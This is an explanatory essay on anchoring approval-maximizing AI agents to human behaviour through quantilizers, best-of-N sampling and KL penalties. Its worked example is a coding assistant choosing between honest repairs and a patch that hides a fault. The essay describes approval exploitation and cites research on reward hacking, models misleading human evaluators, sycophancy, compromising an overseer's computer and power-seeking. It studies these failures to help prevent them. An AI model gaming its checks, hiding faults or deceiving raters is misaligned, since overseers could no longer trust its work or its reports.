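# Anchoring approval-maximizing agents to a human imitation distribution

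## What is an approval-maximizing agent, and why hold it close to human behaviour?

An approval-maximizing agent is an AI system that predicts how highly a particular person, the *overseer*, would rate each available action, then takes the action with the highest predicted rating. The design is an alternative to giving a machine a goal, such as winning a game or earning a profit, and letting it work out how to achieve that goal. It is appealing because people can often tell a good action from a bad one even when they could not write down what they ultimately want. However, overseers make mistakes, and a search for the highest rating tends to find actions they would mistakenly rate highly. One proposed remedy is to keep the agent's actions close to what a human might plausibly have done in the same situation.

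### Arthur and Hugh

The idea comes from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who published it in 2014 and again in 2018, in the essay sequence *Iterated Amplification*. The original essay, *Approval directed agents*, describes a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimated rating. Hugh doesn't need to be present, and most of the time he doesn't rate anything. In a system built from trained neural networks, the estimate would come from an *approval model*, a component that has learned from examples how the overseer rates things. The reward models that companies train on human preferences and use to tune chatbots are approval models in this sense.

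In chess, a machine with the goal of winning plays good moves, including some that nobody understands until later, while Arthur plays moves that Hugh would think good. Christiano accepts that this caps the quality of Arthur's decisions at the lesser of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities. Hugh still has reason to use Arthur instead of playing himself, mostly because consulting a hypothetical Hugh takes little of the real Hugh's time. One Hugh can oversee any number of Arthurs, and the imagined Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than the real one could, with powerful computers, assistants and the benefit of hindsight. He can also rate much smaller things than moves, such as which line of play to examine next. A system that makes billions of small choices, each of which Hugh would endorse after thinking it over, could end up a good deal smarter than Hugh.

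Christiano also expected the design to fail gently. If Hugh were apathetic and looked at proposals only superficially, Arthur would behave lackadaisically, and somebody would notice and fix it. By contrast, a machine with a slightly wrong goal has a reason to hide the error, since its owners would otherwise correct it. Christiano expected people to notice Arthur's mistake quickly unless Hugh deliberately approved of actions that conceal it. But an overseer who can't see the concealment may approve of it without meaning to.

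The rating scale also matters, because approval reflects large losses only if the overseer accounts for them in the ratings. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. If Hugh gives a 1 to the best action and a 0 to everything else, Arthur drives across, because crossing has a 99% chance of earning the 1. To prevent this, Hugh has to give risky behaviour lower ratings, or score a disastrous crossing far below needless caution.

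### The trouble with "most approved"

Christiano's *In defense of maximization* addresses a worry about choosing the action that would get the most approval. He imagines an overseer who reviews a small fraction of a system's proposed actions before it carries them out. The system picks every action to get the best possible rating in case that action is reviewed. But people want good consequences and use approval only as a stand-in, and the two seem especially likely to diverge at the extremes. The top-rated action might be one that misleads the overseer into expecting impossibly good results. The top-rated argument might be the one that best exploits human fallibility. In an extreme case, merely viewing the proposal compromises the overseer's computer, and the system takes control of the ratings.

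*Approval exploitation* means choosing an action whose predicted approval is high because the overseer, or the model of the overseer, is wrong about it. The action's *true value*, or how good it is for the people it serves, may be far lower.

Even a clever overseer can be fooled. In *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues describe a program that writes novels. The program may be much less intelligent than its human reader and still pass off a plagiarized book as original, because disguising an old novel is easier than identifying it.

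Milder cases have already appeared in language models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model against a learned proxy for human approval. Because the proxy was imperfect, the models learned to persuade human evaluators even when the models' answers were wrong. When the experimenters rewarded only correctness, correctness rose, while human approval rose slightly or fell. Flattery follows the same pattern. The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) reports a study by Cheng and colleagues in which 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than human respondents did. People preferred the validating advice, even though those who received it became less willing to accept responsibility or repair a conflict.

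Christiano nonetheless defends maximization, mainly because approval applies to actions rather than to consequences. A machine that searches over all possible outcomes can find endless bizarre ways to meet its goal as literally stated. Searching over actions that an overseer will inspect leaves fewer ways to do this, and the remaining problems (deliberate misunderstandings, attacks on the overseer) seem to him easier to deal with.

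*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) provides experimental support for part of this. In one task, a language model was trained to write tests for a programming problem and then code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning also rewarded the test-writing step when the code later passed, and the model learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy, earning a high measured reward despite writing bad code. MONA used the same ratings but optimized each step only for its own rating. The agent it produced had a lower measured reward but did better on good tests it had never seen. This effect depended on keeping outcomes out of the ratings. In a second task, on loan applications, the cheating returned when the researchers computed approval by letting a frozen copy of the model play out the rest of the episode.

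However, MONA does nothing to prevent cheats that fit into a single step. In an example from the same task, Farquhar and colleagues show that the agent can use its second turn to write code that recognizes the expected test cases and returns the expected answer to each. They argue that such cheats are often easier to detect than long schemes, which is probably right on average but doesn't help when the overseer misses one. The agent also still has an incentive to make a human rater think well of the action they are rating.

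Christiano would address that remaining problem by giving the overseer help from other AI systems. Systems of comparable power could point out misunderstandings, or two agents could argue for rival proposals while the overseer moderates. Slightly weaker systems could check the rating process beforehand for flaws, especially ones that would do irreversible damage the first time they were exploited. He later dropped a related safeguard, in which a weaker system filtered what the stronger ones showed the overseer, because the stronger systems might implicitly communicate with the filter. In that case, the filter's weakness would not guarantee safety.

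Christiano also suggests applying approval to the agent's internal decisions. If Hugh's approval governs each step of Arthur's thinking, Arthur won't look for errors in Hugh's ratings, because Hugh would not approve of looking for them. This would solve the whole problem if anyone could build such an agent. Christiano says that probably the most important open question about the proposal is whether an intelligent agent can work this way without goal-directed behaviour arising inside it.

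Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, suggested having the overseer judge plans by his current views, before any plan can change them, an idea that *Act-based approval-directed agents, for IDA skeptics* (2026) takes up again. (IDA, iterated distillation and amplification, is the training method that Christiano proposed for building such agents.) The overseer would rate a plan to brainwash him highly after it was carried out, but very poorly beforehand. No human can inspect the billions of plans such an agent would consider, so a learned approval model has to judge them in his place. The essay leaves open what happens when this model and the real overseer disagree. This brings back the problem of approval exploitation, because the agent can exploit the model's errors.

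Christiano does not consider any of this a deal-breaker, though he would be more comfortable with systems that did not use their ingenuity to exploit their users.

### A patch that hides the fault

Programming assistants are a simple example, because they can easily satisfy an automatic checker without solving the problem. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) lists shortcuts available to coding agents, such as altering the tests or writing code that works only for the tests they can see. *FrogNano* (2026), which covers the training of a small coding agent, has a category for patches that add a special branch for the reported case, bypassing the defective logic without fixing it.

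When software can recognize such a trick, the obvious solution is to fix the checker. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) patched each exploited check during training and cut cumulative reward hacking from 36.9% to 0.06% across 20 controlled experiments. Anchoring an agent to human behaviour is meant to guard against errors that nobody has found yet.

Suppose, then, that a programmer's assistant must repair a failing program and has three options. The numbers are invented for illustration.

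| Action | Probability that a human does it | Predicted approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary repair | 0.899 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Excellent repair | 0.100 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Patch that only hides the fault | 0.001 | 1.0 | −10 |

The patch gets a perfect rating because the reported failure has gone away and the change looks neat. Its true value is −10 because the fault is still in the program and nobody is looking for it any more.

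The average human scores 0.899 × 0.5 + 0.100 × 0.8 + 0.001 × (−10), or about 0.52 in true value. The approval-maximizing agent hides the fault every time and scores −10. The approval model's error is hard to detect from human work, because the model is exactly right about 999 human repairs in 1,000, and its average approval of them, 0.53, almost matches their average true value. Someone who validated the model on a few hundred human repairs could easily conclude that it was flawless.

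The benefit of getting this right is the excellent repair, valued at 0.8. An agent that hid the fault in fewer than about 2.6% of jobs and produced the excellent repair in all the others would still beat the average human. That threshold is 26 times the rate at which humans hide the fault.

### Staying among human actions

Christiano had argued that agents of this general kind, guided by what their users would do, approve of or want in the short term, are robust to error. Even a very vague understanding of people is enough to guess that they would not approve of being killed. He thought a very wide range of readings around the correct reading of human preferences would be good enough, so a designer would only need to find one of them.

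Commenting on that argument, Ryan Carey accepted it with a restriction. He pictured all possible actions spread over a space so that equal areas hold equal shares of human behaviour. He thought the argument seemed to hold for actions sampled from that space, and that actions close to good-enough behaviour might also be good. But if the agent optimizes instead of sampling from a known human distribution, it again faces unforeseen maxima, bizarre edge cases and potentially catastrophe.

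In the example, humans choose an ordinary repair 89.9% of the time, an excellent one 10%, and the patch 0.1%. Sampling at random from this distribution produces the patch once in a thousand tries on average. A search for the highest approval picks the patch every time, and would still do so if humans chose it only once in a million.

An *anchor* is any rule that limits how far an agent's choices may depart from those of a model that imitates humans. The tightest anchor is pure imitation, where the agent samples an action from the model and takes it. Taylor and colleagues consider doing what a trusted human would have done, given some time to think, a plausible objective for a machine. They also warn that imitating an engineer may require a detailed psychological model of the engineer, and that building one could be much harder than training a machine to do the engineering. A perfect imitator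 in the example earns 0.52, never improves on it, and still hides the fault once in a thousand jobs because people do.

Pure maximization has no anchor to human behaviour. Intermediate methods use the approval ratings to choose actions, but only within limits set by human behaviour. Quantilizers, for instance, draw at random from the best-rated slice of human-like actions, while a KL penalty lowers the agent's score as it drifts away from them. These methods are meant to move probability from the first row of the table to the second without letting much of it reach the third.

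Christiano saw early that some compromise between maximizing approval and imitating people was needed. In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, he thinks that maximizing approval suits weak systems, which are unlikely to fool anyone, and that imitation suits systems powerful enough to imitate people well. But real systems have uneven abilities, and one might be able to manipulate its user without being able to imitate them. His own scheme makes the human do some of the adapting. Hugh, the human, performs the task while trying to pass for Arthur, the AI. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh, and an AI judge called Eva tries to tell them apart. If it works, Arthur learns to do the task in a way both can manage, and nothing in the process optimizes for results in the world. However, Arthur learns only behaviour that both are capable of. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the scheme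 can't teach Arthur to move at all. Plain copying isn't a safe fallback for a system that can't do it well, because, as Christiano points out in *Against mimicry*, the outcome then depends on how the system approximates a target it can't hit.

### Three distributions and the distance between them

"Human-like" is ambiguous, so we need separate names for three distributions. The *human distribution*, H, gives the probability that a human demonstrator would take each action in a given situation. Nobody has direct access to H, so engineers use an *imitation model*, B, trained on a finite record of what people did. B is also called the reference policy or base distribution. The agent's own distribution gives the probabilities with which it acts after approval has influenced it. Anchoring keeps the agent close to B. Whether it also keeps the agent close to H depends on how well B copies people,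 particularly in rare cases. The table above lists H, and for now we can treat B as a perfect copy of it. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) suggests that a finished chatbot is a doubtful choice for B.

The usual measure of how far the agent has moved from B is the *KL divergence*, short for Kullback–Leibler. For each action, divide the agent's probability by B's and take the natural logarithm of the ratio. Then average those logarithms, weighting each action by how often the agent takes it:

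KL(agent ‖ B) = Σ agent(*x*) × ln[agent(*x*) / B(*x*)]

The result is measured in nats and is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Averaging over B's choices instead of the agent's gives a different number, so the result isn't a distance in the everyday sense.

To see how large the difference is, we can treat the two honest repairs as one outcome, so that B repairs honestly with probability 0.999 and hides the fault with probability 0.001. We assume the agent hides the fault one time in ten.

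- Averaging over the agent's choices: 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.001) + 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.999) ≈ 0.37 nats.
- Averaging over B's choices: 0.001 × ln(0.001/0.1) + 0.999 × ln(0.999/0.9) ≈ 0.10 nats.

The agent hides the fault a hundred times as often as a human would. That ratio dominates the first sum because the agent hides the fault often. It contributes little to the second sum because B almost never hides the fault, and nearly all of the 0.10 comes from the agent making honest repairs slightly less often than B. If the agent otherwise keeps to the human mix of ordinary and excellent repairs, its average true value is about −0.52, against +0.52 for the human, even though both divergences look small. The pure maximizer always hides the fault, so its divergence from B is ln(1,000) ≈ 6.9 nats when averaged over its own choices. When averaged over B's choices, the divergence is infinite, because the maximizer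 never makes the honest repairs that B makes 999 times in 1,000.

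## What does sampling from the best-rated human-like actions guarantee?

In 2016, Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer, which samples from the best-rated human-like actions, to replace the maximizer when the score an agent pursues leaves out things its operators care about. *New paper*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement of her work, describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximizer. A quantilizer's expected harm is at most a fixed multiple of the harm a human would do in its place. This guarantee, which doesn't depend on finding the approval model's mistakes, is the quantilizer's main attraction. The guarantee covers a single decision and assumes, as we have so far, that the imitation model B is a perfect copy of the human distribution H. Errors in B weaken it, as does repeating the decision many times.

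### The procedure

The designer chooses a fraction q between 0 and 1. In each situation, the agent then does the following:

1. It ranks the available actions by predicted approval, best first.
2. It works down the ranking, adding up B's probabilities, and stops when the total reaches q. If the last action would overshoot, the agent keeps only the part of its probability that fits.
3. It picks one of the shortlisted actions at random, in proportion to the probability each has kept.

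When q = 1, the shortlist includes everything, so the agent simply imitates. As q approaches 0, the agent becomes a maximizer confined to actions that B might take.

At q = 0.1, the programmer's assistant from the earlier example starts with the patch that hides the fault, which takes up 0.001 of the 0.1 allowance. It fills the remaining 0.099 with excellent repairs. Dividing by 0.1 gives a 1% chance of the patch and a 99% chance of an excellent repair, so the average true value is 0.99 × 0.8 + 0.01 × (−10), or about 0.69, compared with 0.52 for the human.

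At q = 0.01, the patch makes up a tenth of the probability the assistant samples from, so the assistant hides the fault in 10% of jobs and averages 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.28. The best setting is q = 0.101, which admits every excellent repair and no ordinary ones. When q is below about 0.039, the assistant does worse than the human. This decline doesn't show in predicted approval, which rises slightly, from 0.80 to 0.82, as q falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

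### Why the harm has a limit

An action that sits entirely inside the shortlist has its human probability multiplied by 1/q. The action at the cut-off keeps only part of its probability, so it gains less, and everything further down the ranking drops to zero. For every action *x*, then:

agent(*x*) ≤ B(*x*) / q

This is the *ratio cap*. Now take any measure of harm, cost(*x*), that is never negative. Multiplying both sides of the cap by cost(*x*) and adding up over all actions gives:

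Σ agent(*x*) × cost(*x*) ≤ (1/q) × Σ B(*x*) × cost(*x*)

So a quantilizer with q = 0.1 has at most 10 times the human's expected cost, and one with q = 0.01 has at most 100 times.

For an approval-maximizing agent, the natural quantity to bound is the amount by which predicted approval exceeds true value. In the example this is 11 for the patch and zero for both honest repairs, so the human's average is 0.001 × 11 = 0.011. At q = 0.1, the assistant's average can be at most ten times that, or 0.11. Subtracting this from its predicted approval of 0.802 gives a guaranteed true value of at least 0.692. The assistant achieves exactly this minimum because the approval model's entire error falls on the top-rated action, where it does the most harm.

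The proof uses no information about which actions are harmful or how harmful they are. However, it limits harm only relative to what people do, and a quantilizer with q = 0.1 may cause a disaster ten times as often as a person would. For example, if the patch had a true value of −1,000, the human would average −0.47 and the quantilizer would average −9.2.

Choosing q sensibly also requires an estimate of the human's average cost, which is hard to get. If 300 human repairs contain no rating errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is at most about 1%, but we still don't know how large the unseen errors are. If 1% of repairs were overrated by 11, the human's average cost would be 0.11, and the guarantee at q = 0.1 would fall from about 0.69 to about −0.3.

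Sometimes no value of q helps. Without the excellent repair, the assistant could raise its approval only by hiding the fault more often, so every q below 1 would leave it worse than the human.

### Why the quantilizer is the best rule of its kind

Taylor showed that the quantilizer earns the highest predicted approval of any rule that keeps the agent's expected cost to at most 1/q times the human's.

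Any rule that satisfies that limit for every possible non-negative cost must also satisfy the ratio cap. Suppose a rule takes some action *a* with probability greater than B(*a*)/q. If *a* has a cost of 1 and every other action has a cost of 0, the human's expected cost is B(*a*). The agent's expected cost is its probability of taking *a*, which is more than B(*a*)/q and so exceeds the limit.

A quantilizer earns as much approval as possible under the cap. It gives the top-rated action its maximum probability, B(*x*)/q, then does the same for the next action down, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

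A good rule therefore has to randomize. An agent that always takes action *x* makes it 1/B(*x*) times as likely as it is under the human distribution B, and this factor is very large if people rarely take *x*. In *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, Carey (2019) uses this to criticize a common alternative, which adds a score for human-likeness to the ordinary reward and picks the single action with the highest total. When the actions form a continuum, each one has probability zero under the human distribution, and he shows that such a rule can do arbitrarily badly.

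Even with three actions, the weight on human-likeness is a poor substitute for a cap. Suppose the assistant always takes the action with the highest value of approval + λ × ln B(*x*). At λ = 0.05 it makes the excellent repair every time and scores 0.8, better than any quantilizer, but at λ = 0.04 it hides the fault every time and scores −10. A designer who didn't already know about the patch couldn't tell whether a given λ was large enough to prevent this.

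### Best-of-N as a practical version

An agent can't rank every repair a programmer might write, but it can draw N actions from B and pick at random among the M with the highest predicted approval. It picks any particular draw with probability at most 1/M, and an action *x* appears N × B(*x*) times on average, so the agent takes *x* with probability at most (N/M) × B(*x*). If it draws 1,000 repairs and picks among the best 100, each repair is at most 10 times as likely as under B, which is the same cap as for a quantilizer with q = 0.1.

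The usual method in language modelling is *best-of-N*, which sets M to 1 and takes the highest-rated draw. It makes no action more than N times as likely as it is under B. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probabilities. Let F(*x*) be the chance that a single draw from B is rated no higher than *x*, and F⁻(*x*) the chance that it is rated strictly lower. If no two actions share a rating, best-of-N returns *x* with probability F(*x*)^N − F⁻(*x*)^N. For the top-rated action, with human probability *p*, this is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N, the chance that it appears among the N draws.

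The table applies these formulas to the repair example.

| Agent | Hides the fault | Predicted approval | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.1% | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.1 | 1% | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | 10% | 0.82 | −0.28 |
| Best-of-10 | 1% | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Best-of-100 | 10% | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 63% | 0.93 | −6.03 |
| Pure maximizer | 100% | 1.00 | −10.00 |

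Best-of-10 and the quantilizer with q = 0.1 have the same ratio cap and hide the fault about equally often. The quantilizer scores higher because in about a third of jobs, all ten of best-of-10's draws are ordinary repairs, and it must pick one of them. Best-of-N never scores above 0.59 in this example, and from N = 25 upwards the assistant is worse than the human.

Large values of N also add little improvement, even as measured by the approval model's ratings. Beirami and colleagues prove that best-of-N wins at most N/(N + 1) of its comparisons with a single draw from the reference policy. Going from 10 draws to 1,000 raises that limit only from 91% to 99.9%, while the ratio cap grows a hundredfold.

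Researchers often use the formula KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N to report how far best-of-N has moved from B. Beirami and colleagues show that this is only an upper bound. If B has two equally likely outputs, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. In the repair example with N = 10, the formula gives 1.40 nats and the true figure is 0.90. The formula is accurate when N isn't too large and each output is very unlikely, as with long passages of text. Neither figure measures how much of the movement went towards the patch.

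Best-of-N has a weakness, because N sets both how much computing the agent does and how hard it selects. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, prove that a well-chosen N can make the method as good as any, provided B gives enough probability to everything a good policy would do, but that the method exploits the reward model once N is too large. Their own method, InferenceTimePessimism, also draws N samples, but its rule for accepting them penalizes large departures from B. A separate parameter sets the size of the penalty, so extra samples don't make the results worse. Sampling with a fixed ratio of N to M has a similar advantage. Picking among the best 1,000 of 10,000 repairs keeps the cap at 10, and the extra samples only bring the agent closer to a true quantilizer.

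More computing can't make up for a bad approval model, though. Huang and colleagues prove this for every method that samples from B and rates the samples. In the worst case, such a method falls short of a better policy by an amount that grows with the approval model's average squared error on B's actions and with how far the better policy departs from B.

### When approval can be too low as well as too high

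The cost in the bound can't be negative, so the guarantee on true value holds only if the approval model never underrates an action. Carey analyzes what happens without that assumption. An action's *hidden value* (Carey's term is implicit reward) is its true value minus its predicted approval. In the example, the patch has a hidden value of −11 and the honest repairs have a hidden value of 0. Carey assumes that the average hidden value of human actions is at least −*k*, because a teacher who leaves something out of the instructions should at least demonstrate it properly. In the example, *k* is 0.011. The best strategy then depends on how high or low hidden value can go.

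**Limited above.** Suppose no action is better than its rating by more than *c*, though some may be far worse. Extending a theorem of Taylor's, Carey proves that the quantilizer's average true value is at least:

predicted approval − *k*/q − *c* × (1 − q)/q

He also proves that no method has a better guarantee than quantilizing in this case, if pure imitation counts as quantilizing with q = 1. With *c* = 0, the formula gives the same 0.69 as before at q = 0.1. Allowing for hidden benefits of just 0.1 lowers this by 0.9, to −0.21, because many small benefits can offset a large harm in the human average. If 999 repairs in 1,000 were each 0.1 better than they looked, the patch could have a hidden value of −111 without pulling the human average below −0.011. In this example, pure imitation has the best guarantee once actions might be more than about 0.02 better than their ratings.

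**Limited below.** Now suppose no action is worse than its rating by more than *c*, but hidden benefits can be any size. Pure optimization guarantees the highest available approval minus *c*, while pure imitation guarantees the human's average approval minus *k*. No strategy can guarantee more than the better of these two. With *c* = 0.3, the repair assistant is guaranteed 0.7 if it always takes the top-rated action and 0.52 if it imitates. Quantilizing with q = 0.1 guarantees only 0.50, because it drops the ordinary repair, where a small hidden benefit could offset losses on the two actions it keeps.

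**If unseen harm and good are both unlimited, only pure imitation has any guarantee.** Suppose each excellent repair does 1,000 units of unseen harm and each ordinary repair does about 111 units of unseen good. For a human, the two cancel out on average. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes excellent repairs 99% of the time, so it does about 990 units of net harm per job. Carey proves that such a case exists for every strategy that differs at all from the human distribution, and that the net harm can be arbitrarily large.

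Overseers underrate some actions, such as a dull repair that may close a security hole nobody had noticed. The favourable case can therefore fail, although it looks natural because approval exploitation depends on overrating. For a narrow job with modest stakes, a designer can reasonably argue that hidden benefits are small, although the example shows how small they may need to be. The argument is much harder to make for an agent that can act freely in the world. These results describe the worst case, in which hidden value is placed where it does the most damage. In Carey's game experiments, quantilizers beat optimizers even where no theorem guaranteed that they would.

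### Ordinary actions with enormous consequences

Taylor worried about a realistic version of the unlimited case. Most ordinary actions may have very good or very bad effects through long chains of events, as when a slight delay on the road changes who meets whom. When people act, these effects roughly cancel out. A quantilizer might keep or multiply the harm that human actions cause while losing the benefits that balanced it.

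Suppose each excellent repair comes in two equally common variants. Years later, one leads to a benefit of 100 and the other to a harm of 100. If the approval model rates the harmful variant slightly higher, a quantilizer with q = 0.05 fills its shortlist with the patch and the harmful variant, and loses about 98 per job. The basic cost bound still holds if we define cost as how much worse an action is than doing nothing, with a minimum of zero. But the human's expected cost is about 5 per job, so the bound of 20 times that is about 100, which is too high to be useful protection.

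However, this damage occurs only if approval is correlated with the distant effects. If the ratings are unrelated to which variant is harmful, the quantilizer picks both variants equally often and their effects cancel out, as they do for people. An overseer who can't foresee what a repair will lead to in ten years can favour the harmful variant only by accident. The worry is therefore less serious for an agent guided by ordinary human approval than for one that predicts far-off consequences and ranks its actions by them. The second agent has to value those consequences correctly, because any systematic mistake about them will influence its shortlist. Christiano suggested an approval model that predicts what the overseer would think in hindsight, and an agent using it would be closer to the second kind.

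### Is a quantilizer just an optimizer with a short message?

Another objection is that quantilizing amounts to optimizing with restricted output, an old idea for containing AI systems that safety researchers had not found satisfactory. In a fixed, numbered list of actions drawn at random from B, on average one in every 1/q belongs to the top fraction q. An optimizer that can only send the number of an entry on this list therefore needs about log₂(1/q) bits to pick an action as good as a quantilizer's, which is about 3.3 bits for q = 0.1 and 10 bits for q = 0.001.

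Conversely, there are fewer than 2^(*n*+1) messages of at most *n* bits. If B spreads its probability over short messages, the best one has enough probability to make up a small quantilizer's entire shortlist. The two designs therefore achieve nearly the same score. A message of a few dozen bits might be enough to set off something dangerous, such as a short program that builds a maximizer.

The first half of the argument is correct and helps in thinking about q, because it shows how much selection a quantilizer can do. The second half relies on a base distribution that favours whatever is short to write down, whereas a human distribution favours what people do. The repair assistant has only three options, so a two-bit message can specify any of them, and an optimizer limited to such a message would choose the patch every time. A quantilizer with the corresponding q of 1/4 hides the fault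 in 0.4% of jobs.

The designs become similar if common human actions get short codes and rare ones get long codes. In an efficient code, the excellent repair takes about 3.3 bits and the patch about 10, so an optimizer limited to four bits can't output the patch. This suggests that limiting output can be reasonably safe when the code is based on human behaviour. The objection is stronger when q is very small. At one in a billion, the agent applies about 30 bits of selection, and its shortlist can be filled with actions that hardly anyone would ever take.

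### Does quantilizing encourage power-seeking?

Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, prove a result that seems to count against quantilizers. In their Pac-Man example, the player can die immediately or survive to reach a cherry or an apple. If a set of preferences ranks death first, swapping the values of death and the cherry ranks the cherry first, and swapping the values of death and the apple ranks the apple first. So at least twice as many rearrangements of the preferences favour survival as favour death. More generally, if gaining power opens up *n* times as many outcomes, then at least *n* times as many rearrangements of any given preferences favour gaining power as favour doing without it.

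The result requires only that the agent's decision procedure be *retargetable*, meaning that a change in preferences can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. The agent doesn't have to maximize anything. Turner and Tadepalli show that the result covers agents that settle for any outcome above a threshold, agents that take the best of *k* random draws, and quantilizers.

But their theorems about quantilizers and the best of *k* draws both assume that the base distribution is uniform over the available outcomes. An agent that picks outcomes uniformly at random already favours the larger set, before its preferences have any effect. They point out elsewhere that picking a random outcome is very different from acting at random, just as driving to a randomly chosen destination is different from turning the steering wheel at random. A ratio cap offers little protection when the base distribution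 is uniform over outcomes. If the three repairs each had a probability of one third, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 would fill its whole shortlist with the patch.

A human base distribution limits how often a quantilizer takes actions that people rarely take. If people in the agent's position would seize control of a resource once in a million decisions, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 does so at most once in 10,000, however its approval model rates the options. The same limit applies to building a maximizer and handing the job over to it. An agent looking for any good enough plan might well do this, since a maximizer would be very effective, but MIRI notes that a quantilizer could avoid it if such delegation is very unlikely under its base distribution. Turner and Tadepalli list decision-making that isn't retargetable among the cases their results don't cover. There is also a wider dispute about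 this family of theorems, and Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how far they bear on the risk of an existential catastrophe.

Their result does point to a real weakness when the task is hard. Suppose people succeed at some ambitious project once in 1,000 attempts, and a tenth of the successes involve taking power from others. That happens in one attempt in 10,000, which looks safe enough. But an agent that nearly always succeeds needs a q of about 0.001, so that its shortlist contains only successes, and it then takes power one time in ten. Raising q doesn't help much if the operators discard the failures and rerun the agent until it succeeds, because they are then selecting the successes themselves.

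## How does a KL penalty toward a human-like policy differ?

A quantilizer limits how much likelier any single action can become than it is under the imitation model B. Most training on human preferences uses a softer penalty, lowering the agent's score in proportion to its KL divergence from B. Under this penalty, an agent can make a few rare actions vastly more likely as long as it stays close to B on average. In the repair example, that is enough to make the assistant much worse than the human it started out imitating.

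### The objective and its solution

The agent chooses its probabilities to make this quantity as large as possible:

Σ agent(*x*) × approval(*x*) − β × KL(agent ‖ B)

The first term is expected approval, and β is the penalty per nat of divergence from B. The agent imitates B when β is very large and becomes a pure maximizer as β approaches zero.

Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the solution step by step. Both terms are averages over the agent's choices, so they combine into one:

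−β × Σ agent(*x*) × ln[agent(*x*) / (B(*x*) × exp(approval(*x*)/β))]

The products B(*x*) × exp(approval(*x*)/β) don't add up to 1. Dividing each of them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution, which we can call the target. The objective is then:

β × ln Z − β × KL(agent ‖ target)

The agent can't change Z, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best agent therefore copies the target:

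agent(*x*) = B(*x*) × exp(approval(*x*)/β) / Z

A KL penalty multiplies each action's human probability by a factor that grows exponentially with approval. *GARDO* (2025), a paper on training image generators, restates this for pairs of outputs. The odds between two actions are their odds under B times exp(approval gap/β). At β = 0.0635, every extra 0.044 of approval doubles an action's odds. The patch that hides the fault is rated 0.2 higher than the excellent repair, so its odds against that repair rise 23-fold, from 1 to 100 to about 1 to 4. In a quantilizer, by contrast, approval determines which actions make the shortlist, but two actions wholly on the list keep the odds they had under B.

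### Approval as evidence

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that the solution has the form of Bayes' rule. B is the prior, exp(approval/β) is the weight of the evidence, and the agent's distribution is the posterior. To make this exact, they shift approval so that it is never positive and exp(approval) can serve as a probability. For example, if a text's approval is the logarithm of the probability that it is inoffensive, and β = 1, the best agent's distribution is B conditioned on the text being inoffensive.

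This gives the penalty a purpose even when the ratings are perfect. Without it, the best policy produces only the top-rated output. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse, and cite work on translation, summarization and dialogue in which models trained this way became repetitive and less fluent. Their reading also distinguishes choosing the wrong target from failing to reach it. Approval exploitation is the first kind of failure, because an assistant that performs the Bayesian update perfectly still hides the fault.

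In the Bayesian reading, a small β treats one approval model's opinion as if many independent reviewers had given it. With β = 1, the evidence favours the patch over an ordinary repair by 1.65 to 1. Lowering β to 0.0635 raises that ratio to roughly the sixteenth power, or about 2,600 to 1. Sixteen independent reviewers who agreed might justify such confidence, but consulting one approval model 16 times doesn't, because it overlooks the same hidden fault every time.

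Korbak and colleagues describe their account as preliminary. It offers little help in choosing β, and they say it doesn't yet explain why reward grew roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence in experiments by Bai and colleagues. If approval is normally distributed under B, the formula does give that relationship across the best agents for different values of β, but training need not pass through those agents. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that results about the ideal end point only suggest what happens in practice, where an explicit penalty often gives much the same result as stopping training once the divergence reaches a threshold.

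### How the penalty became standard, and what it anchors to

Jaques and colleagues used a KL penalty to fine-tune sequence generators in 2017. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) combined the penalty with a reward model that learned to predict which of four outputs people would choose. The language model then trained on the predicted reward minus β × ln[agent(*x*)/B(*x*)]. The researchers either fixed β or adjusted it during training to hold the divergence near a chosen value.

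This became the usual method for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Lambert writes that most implementations still used the penalty in 2026. The main exception is reasoning models trained on problems with checkable answers. Many of their developers dropped the penalty because the training runs were longer and the rewards were harder to exploit.

Most implementations compute the KL penalty by averaging over the agent's choices, which is convenient because training already samples from the agent. This also catches the patch better than averaging in the other direction, as the earlier comparison of the two averages showed.

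The reference policy is usually the model after supervised fine-tuning, according to *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026). That model is a fairly literal imitation of people, because pretraining teaches it to predict text mostly written by people and fine-tuning teaches it to predict demonstrations of good answers. Lambert shows that the usual fine-tuning loss equals, up to a constant, the KL divergence from the demonstrations to the model. When skilled people write the demonstrations, the fine-tuned model's answers approximate what those people would write.

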